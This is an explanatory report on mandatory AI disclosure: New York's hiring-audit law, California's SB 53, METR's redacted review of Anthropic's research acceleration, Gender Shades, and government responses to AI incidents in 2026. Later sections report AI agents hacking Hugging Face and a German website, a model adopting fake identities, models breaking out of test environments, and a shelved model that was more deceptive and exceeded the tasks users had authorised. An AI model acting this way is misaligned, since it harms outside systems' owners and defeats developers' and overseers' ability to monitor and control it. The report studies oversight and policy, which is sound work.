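METR publishes its time-horizon estimates voluntarily, and AI companies largely choose what goes into their system cards. Two American laws make some publication mandatory. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced AI models. Researchers know much more about the results of the New York law, which the city has enforced since July 2023.

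### What a New York bias audit calculates

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

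impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 300 men and 200 women and passes 90 of the men and 48 of the women to the next stage. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

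US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks capable people. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

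### Why so few audits are public

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audits from only 18 of the employers and notices about the tool from 13. The sample included employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it mostly covers professional jobs. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the number of audits found.

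Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers should have posted an audit, so the 5% that did cannot be read as a compliance rate. The law applies only if a tool outweighs every other factor in a decision, is the only factor, or overrules human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, and two employers using identical software could decide differently. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law or that it had nothing to publish.

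Some employers may also be hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that withholds an audit risks a city fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but its lawyers could reasonably prefer that to posting a low ratio, which may give evidence to someone who wants to sue.

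A larger collection suggests that employers do not hide every bad result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits found by November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure and the nine in 386 can both be right, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios and each has an independent 2% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is about 45%. A company could then say that 98% of its ratios met the rule of thumb while a critic said that its audit had failed it, much as with the two error rates of the weapons filter.

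### Whether job applicants could use the results

Applicants would benefit directly from an audit only if they could find it, understand it and had some choice to make. The Cornell students had an hour of training and still described the search as frustrating. They often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Some employers put the documents in a page footer, and others in a list of common questions or a drop-down menu. The researchers had told students to flag anything that could plausibly be an audit, and only 31% of the documents they flagged were audits.

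Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct audit reports and judged that none explained enough for an applicant to make an informed decision. The law does not even require an audit to explain that a lower ratio means a more unequal result. The researchers based their judgment on reading the reports and did not test whether applicants understood them. But the reports are mostly tables of unfamiliar rates with little explanation, and people did poorly with such tables in the experiments on confusion matrices.

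Some auditors and vendors add simple verdicts, which could mislead people more than the tables do. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that coloured every result green, meaning "clear", even though it contained no data from real applicants. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, but the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool on anything.

An applicant who understood the ratio perfectly could still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for several reasons:

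- The figures may describe other employers. The rules let an auditor pool data from companies that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much came from the company they are applying to.
- The applicants may be invented. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.
- Small groups may be missing. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.
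- Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them.

The last problem can greatly change a result. In the example above, suppose the tool also screened 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women it rejected, the selection rate for women would be 48 out of 240, or 20%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 40 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.22. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumes the worst case for every group, which is unlikely. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share was 28%.

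City rules leave many of these choices to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Finally, applicants have few choices. The law does not generally entitle them to a human review, so someone who dislikes a tool may only be able to apply elsewhere. Employers also do not have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool cannot tell whether a person would have treated their group better or worse.

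### How well the city enforced the law

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

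The city had also relied on complaints, and received only two during the period under review. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because people rarely complain that a document is missing if they have never heard of it. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that an AI tool is screening them.

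Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They expect stronger enforcement, which would benefit the consultancy they write for because it sells the audits the law requires.

### What SB 53 makes public

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It differs from the New York law in who has to publish and in how much goes to the government alone:

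| | Local Law 144 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers that judge their hiring tool to be within the law's definition | Developers of frontier AI models, with the fullest duties for the largest companies |
| What they publish | A summary of a yearly bias audit, and a notice to candidates | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model |
| What goes only to the government | Nothing as a matter of routine | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and reports of serious safety incidents |
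| Who does the testing | An independent auditor | The developer, which has to state how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Required result | None | None, because each developer sets its own risk thresholds |

The private material goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers can also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

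SB 53 largely avoids the problem of null compliance. Few companies build frontier models, and most are well known, so a missing framework is much easier to notice than a missing hiring audit. Judging whether a published framework is any good is harder. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, while New York requires one but has the auditor answer only a narrow question.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that legislators may choose the wrong rules if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say.

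Checking is less developed than disclosure. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still consider basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which has to file under the law, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is hiring people who can interpret the filings.

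A limited search found no systematic assessment of the quality of the first year's disclosures and no count of the state employees who read them. The clearest result so far is that New York State and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This shows that the law influenced other legislators, but it doesn't show that anything published under the law influenced them.

The average Foundation Model Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall does not mean that each company became less open by that amount, because the 2025 edition changed many of its questions and rated some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. According to TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, the largest gaps in disclosure concerned training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models. The 2025 edition came before SB 53's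 publication duties took effect in January 2026, so it shows how much companies left out when disclosure was mostly voluntary. A later edition would be a better test of the law.

### What METR could not publish about Anthropic

Even specialists with unusual access may be unable to show readers the evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an agreement with the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

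METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

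Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, because a description of what speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs. Withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions served which purpose.

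The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another specialist might have reached a different figure. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

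These terms were better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted any of it, but the reviewers relied only on the company's own internal report. The outside auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, will also face the question of what they may publish.

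The British Parliament has also tried to see the evidence. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

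### How the August report understated the acceleration

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR could read. That version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

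METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe at the time. But METR found that the report had understated the acceleration of R&D, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence may still have been literally true. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But "not yet by a factor of 2" also fits a speed-up of 1.2, and readers could not have known that Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2, or that the company was unsure whether the speed-up was above or below that. A comprehension test would not have caught this, because someone could understand every word of the public report and still be misinformed.

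### Whether it is enough for experts to read the reports

Most Americans support requiring AI companies to publish their safety results, although few are likely to read them. Defenders of disclosure can reply that only a few specialists need to read a report closely, because they can find its mistakes and tell journalists, legislators and courts. Companies that expect this scrutiny may also take more care with what they write.

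In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of model use that had a small sample and badly framed questions. Most readers would not have noticed these problems. Within about three weeks of METR publishing its November findings, a parliamentary committee was questioning the company, and the committee's members did not need to understand benchmark statistics to do so.

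Requiring disclosure may also change companies' behaviour before anyone reads the results. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to change hiring by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is one company's account, and it does not show that its hiring became fairer.

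Critics can point to the same law as evidence that compulsory disclosure produces paperwork. Employers paid for audits and auditors gained a market, but applicants could seldom find or use the published results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that a law meant to change companies by informing consumers can create a lot of work for those consumers. If the work is hard, they won't do it, and the companies will face no pressure. A published audit may make matters worse if an employer uses it to reassure people about a tool that the audit barely tested.

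Having expert readers does not fully answer this objection. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They showed that the audits were poor evidence about bias, but in 2025 they knew of no enforcement action by the city. Specialists also make mistakes when they pass results on. Within four days, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's findings for a wide audience in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR had offered that range as a judgment, and its statistical interval applied only to the benchmark index.

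Legislators could fix some of the paperwork problem by changing details of the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on overwriting old versions. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that it covers any software that ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. They would also require figures for the human alternative. These changes would make the audits much easier for experts to read, and the central collection and standard format would also help journalists and applicants find them.

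A public collection would not cover evidence that companies may lawfully keep secret. The only independent readers of that evidence are government staff and any evaluators the company admits. California's private filings will be useful only if the state has people who can tell a sound risk assessment from a weak one. New York's experience is a warning, since the city found one case where the Comptroller found 17. California could check its staff in the same way, by asking independent specialists to review a sample of filings the staff have already read and comparing the problems each group finds.

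## Government decisions that followed published tests

New York and California can make companies publish test results, but officials still decide whether to act on them. In three cases, officials acted after AI test results appeared. Several American cities banned facial recognition after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of facial analysis software. In April 2026, the US Treasury called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That September, after a summer of safety incidents and worrying reports, the White House and six companies agreed on outside audits. All of these decisions may also have had other causes.

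### How to judge whether a report changed a decision

Nobody can observe what officials would have decided without a report, so any judgment of its influence depends on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Weak sign of influence | Strong sign of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The decision came some time after the report | Officials had no plan to act, then acted soon after the report |
| What officials knew | The report was public | Records show that officials read it or received a briefing on it |
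| Stated reasons | Officials mentioned the general problem | Officials cited the particular result |
| Rival causes | A scandal or campaign pushed in the same direction | Little else had changed |
| Likely outcome otherwise | Similar governments acted without such a report | Similar governments without such a report did nothing |

Officials' stated reasons are the easiest evidence of a report's influence to find, but they can greatly exaggerate that influence. Suppose 100 city councils are considering a ban on some technology, and 30 would pass one without any audit. An audit then shows that the technology often fails, and 36 pass a ban. All 36 may cite the audit because it is a good argument, but it changed only six decisions. Stated reasons can also understate influence, as when officials act on a private briefing that they never mention.

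### What Gender Shades found

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mainly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a good score on them revealed little about anyone else. The researchers therefore assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. The error rates were:

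| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 35% is very poor. IBM could still have advertised its software as 88% accurate. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of each company's errors.

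The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because they were similar in quality to the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women.

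### Companies that the first audit named

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, and the public learned the results in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
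|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

There is good evidence that the Gender Shades audit changed what the companies did. All three received the results and released new versions within seven months. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs.

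The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they could have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Amazon's later results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. After the second audit named Amazon, the company updated its software, and *Saving Face* (2020) found a gap of 0.5 percentage points between the groups on which the software performed best and worst, down from 31.4 points in 2018.

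*Saving Face* used different photographs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But software from another company, Clarifai, had a gap of 19.1 points on the new photographs, so they were not simply easier.

The improvements were also narrow. *Saving Face* found large differences between groups on other tasks, and suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. Companies can also choose a flattering way to measure their progress. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 17%.

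### Bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, 15 months after the Gender Shades audit appeared, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Its supervisors passed the ordinance by 8 votes to 1. According to the news site MeriTalk, the ordinance said the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live without constant government monitoring. The first reason fits the audit's findings, but the second would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

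San Francisco had also begun to reconsider its policy long before the Gender Shades audit. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green in 2014. An automatic licence plate reader had mistaken her car for a stolen one, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. San Francisco might have passed a surveillance law without the audit, although the audit may have helped persuade supervisors to include an outright ban on facial recognition.

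Six weeks after the San Francisco vote, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) presented the results to the House science committee. Kamala Harris, then a senator, also cited Gender Shades in letters to federal agencies. Members of Congress later proposed federal limits on facial recognition, but hearings, letters and bills do not always lead to a decision.

Boston's council voted unanimously in June 2020 to ban the use of face surveillance. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that Ricardo Arroyo, one of the ban's sponsors, said the technology was wildly inaccurate for people of colour. The article then gives an MIT finding about darker-skinned women, but in the reporter's words rather than Arroyo's. The City of Boston's *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance* also cites lower accuracy for African American and Asian American and Pacific Islander faces. Gender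 Shades could not have been the only basis for that claim, because it included no faces from Asian parliaments.

Gender Shades also tested whether software could tell men from women, whereas police use facial recognition to identify people. Better evidence on identification was available by the time Boston voted. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

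Boston had several other reasons to act that month:

- The vote came after news that police in Michigan had wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, as the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) notes.
- Protests against racism and police brutality were putting pressure on politicians across the country. The digital rights group EFF credits them, along with local campaigners, for growing support for limits on surveillance.
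- Five other Massachusetts communities had passed bans during the previous year.
- The city was not using the technology, so a ban cost it very little.

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon also announced limits on selling facial recognition to police that June. The protests, which had begun only weeks earlier, are a more likely reason for the timing than Gender Shades, which was more than two years old. The audit had already made poor accuracy a familiar objection to the technology, which probably made bans easier to defend. But no known city records show that a city would have voted differently without the audit.

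### Claude Mythos and the bank chiefs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave only selected companies access because of its hacking ability. Government responses came within days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before April 7 | Anthropic discusses the model's cyber capabilities with US officials |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell meet the heads of large banks |
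| April 9 | Bloomberg breaks the news of the meeting |
| April 10 | The Bank of Canada meets that country's major banks to discuss the model |
| April 17 | White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |

The bank meeting was meant to ensure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to a source in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended.

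This meeting took place on the day Anthropic announced the model, so the public system card is unlikely to have prompted it. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the Treasury arranged the meeting at short notice, and many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Press coverage of the meeting came two days later.

That leaves Anthropic's private talks with officials as the most likely source, though the evidence is indirect. Neither Bloomberg nor Azhar and colleagues reported what Bessent and Powell had read or who had briefed them, and their accounts of the meeting's purpose come from anonymous sources. Regulators already considered cyber attacks one of the biggest risks to banks, which probably made them more receptive to a warning but does not explain why they called a meeting about one model that week.

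If this account is right, Anthropic's test results influenced officials without their needing to read the published report. Publication may have mattered more abroad. The Bank of Canada held its meeting three days after the announcement and a day after Bloomberg's first story, so Canadian officials could have been responding to the report, the news coverage or a call from their American counterparts.

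### What the White House wanted from Anthropic

The talks on April 17 had more than one purpose. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Trump adviser says Wiles got involved partly because of complaints about the dispute, and wanted to hear Amodei out and determine which of his claims were true. The Treasury and other agencies also wanted access to Mythos, which could help them find weaknesses in their own systems.

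Officials therefore had reason to believe the test results mattered, both because the model could help attackers and because it could be useful to the government. Even a completely sceptical official might have attended to learn whether the model was worth buying. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic was succeeding in using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

Critics had suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to promote its product. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, had often accused the company of scaring people, but he thought this warning was "more on the real side". His stated reason was that models that get better at writing code should also get better at finding flaws in it (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). He could have made this general argument about AI without seeing any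 of Anthropic's results.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models. The institute concluded that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security, a narrower claim than Anthropic's that it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The two statements are compatible, because a model that can find a flaw in a widely used program can't necessarily break into a well-defended bank. But officials who read only one statement could reach very different conclusions about how worried banks should be, depending on which one they read.

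It is unclear whether the government influenced the release itself. According to Bloomberg, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the limited release as its own precaution. Both accounts could be true if the company had already planned to restrict access and then promised officials that it would.

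### Testing policy after Mythos

Mythos clearly led to meetings, but its effect on testing policy is harder to establish. Before the April 17 talks, a White House official told Boak and O'Brien that any new technology the federal government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. That requirement would apply to government purchases and would not stop a company from selling an untested model to other customers.

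By November, people were asking how independent the government's own testers were. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nothing in the public record links the request to Mythos. Closer ties could bring test results to senior officials sooner, but could also make it harder for staff to publish a result that embarrasses the administration.

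A limited search also found no later British decision on testing policy that officials attributed to Mythos. The institute's evaluation shows that the British government could test the model and publish a conclusion within days of the announcement, but it is not evidence that the conclusion changed any rule.

### Congress after the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Around the same time, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessors but harder to monitor. The next day, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's models had also hacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without announcing it.

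For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) asked people in Congress whether it would respond to those concerns. Most politely indicated that it would not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan had each called for hearings on the Hugging Face hack, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking the Speaker to schedule some, but no committee appeared to be preparing one.

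Much of the reason was the congressional calendar. The Senate was in recess until September 14, and the House had cancelled two weeks of sessions so members could campaign for the midterm elections. The House had about six working weeks left in the year and the Senate about eight. Members also had a budget bill and a war with Iran to deal with.

Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Irwin expected neither this bill nor another recent one on AI agents to advance. The sponsors of both bills were responding to events, but a bill without enough support to pass does not change government policy.

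### Proposals for a federal law

OpenAI itself then asked Congress for regulation. On September 9 it called for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident-reporting rules and compulsory alignment tests before a model's release, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

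This last request closely matches what had just happened at OpenAI, which suggests that the incidents shaped the proposal. The company may also have had commercial motives. A large developer can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. Stanciuc notes that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind.

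A bipartisan proposal followed on November 19, when Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require the most advanced developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. The government could fine companies that broke the rules and, in an emergency, stop a dangerous model.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, two of the sponsors gave recent events as a reason for the legislation. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Maloy argued only that companies should show they have done the necessary work and let outsiders check it. None of the three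 named a particular evaluation.

The incidents probably made the proposal seem more urgent, but its main requirements resemble those of California's SB 53, which legislators passed before the Hugging Face hack. The emergency power goes further than SB 53 and is easier to link to models that escape their developers' control. In November the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so the proposal was not yet a formal bill.

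### The White House Accord

The White House acted before Congress did. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

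*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. The timing supports this, and so does the content, since outside checks are an obvious remedy when companies miss or conceal what their models are doing. But this is a journalist's interpretation, and Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself, praising its "tremendous self-policing".

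The accord may also have appealed to the signatories as a milder alternative to legislation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. A president who wanted faster AI development and companies that wanted to avoid strict rules could both have welcomed it for political reasons. But without the incidents, it would probably have been harder to get six rivals to sign a document about audits that September.

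The White House later set deadlines for the general promise. On December 3 it said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what the companies must meet.

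The commitments remain voluntary, but they are the clearest change in US testing policy after the events of the summer, because specific companies agreed to specific dates.

### Whether incidents or reports had more influence

Politicians responded more visibly to the Hugging Face hack than to the British institute's report. The hearing requests Irwin describes and the complaint Jacobs made in November were both about the hack. One reason may be that a hack is easier to understand. To interpret an evaluation, an official has to ask how closely the test resembled ordinary use. When a model breaks into another company's systems, there is a victim, and the model's ability to do it is not in doubt.

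The hack may have been more serious than anything the institute described, so the comparison is not a fair test of incidents against reports. A fairer test would compare the same behaviour in a sealed test and in an incident that caused real damage. Message tests have used the Hugging Face incident to persuade voters, but did not include such a comparison.

Incidents can also affect public debate only after someone reports them. OpenAI's models hacked the German website in May, but Reuters did not reveal it until September. Even the Hugging Face hack reached some politicians through other people's analysis. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the hack for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover of the kind she had warned about. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely shared account of it. Irwin reports that these posts got the attention of Sanders, who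 called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development.

Cotra's 50% was a judgment about how far the events had gone, not a measurement or a probability of takeover. Sanders may have wanted a pause anyway, since he had already called for AI development to slow down. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a journalist has connected specific technical commentary with a legislator's statement. The effects of the hack and the analysis are difficult to separate, because the analysis depended on the hack and led more people to see it as a warning about losing control of AI.

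### A model that OpenAI shelved

Test results can have a much more direct effect inside a company. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

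The evidence of influence is unusually good here because the people who made the decision had the results, had the power to stop the release and gave the results as their reason. No legislator had to find or understand a system card. However, this does not meet the definition of policy influence because no official decision changed.

Outside pressure may still have contributed. The decision became public the day before the accord, after weeks of criticism over the hacks. Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though, according to Irwin, some employees were "deeply concerned" about it. The newer model may have done worse in tests, or OpenAI may have become stricter because more people were watching. Only the company's records could show how much each factor mattered.

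Companies also do not always act on what their staff find. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives had learned of the risk without needing a clearer format or a shorter summary. A government that relies on companies' internal tests therefore also needs a way to find out when companies ignore the results.
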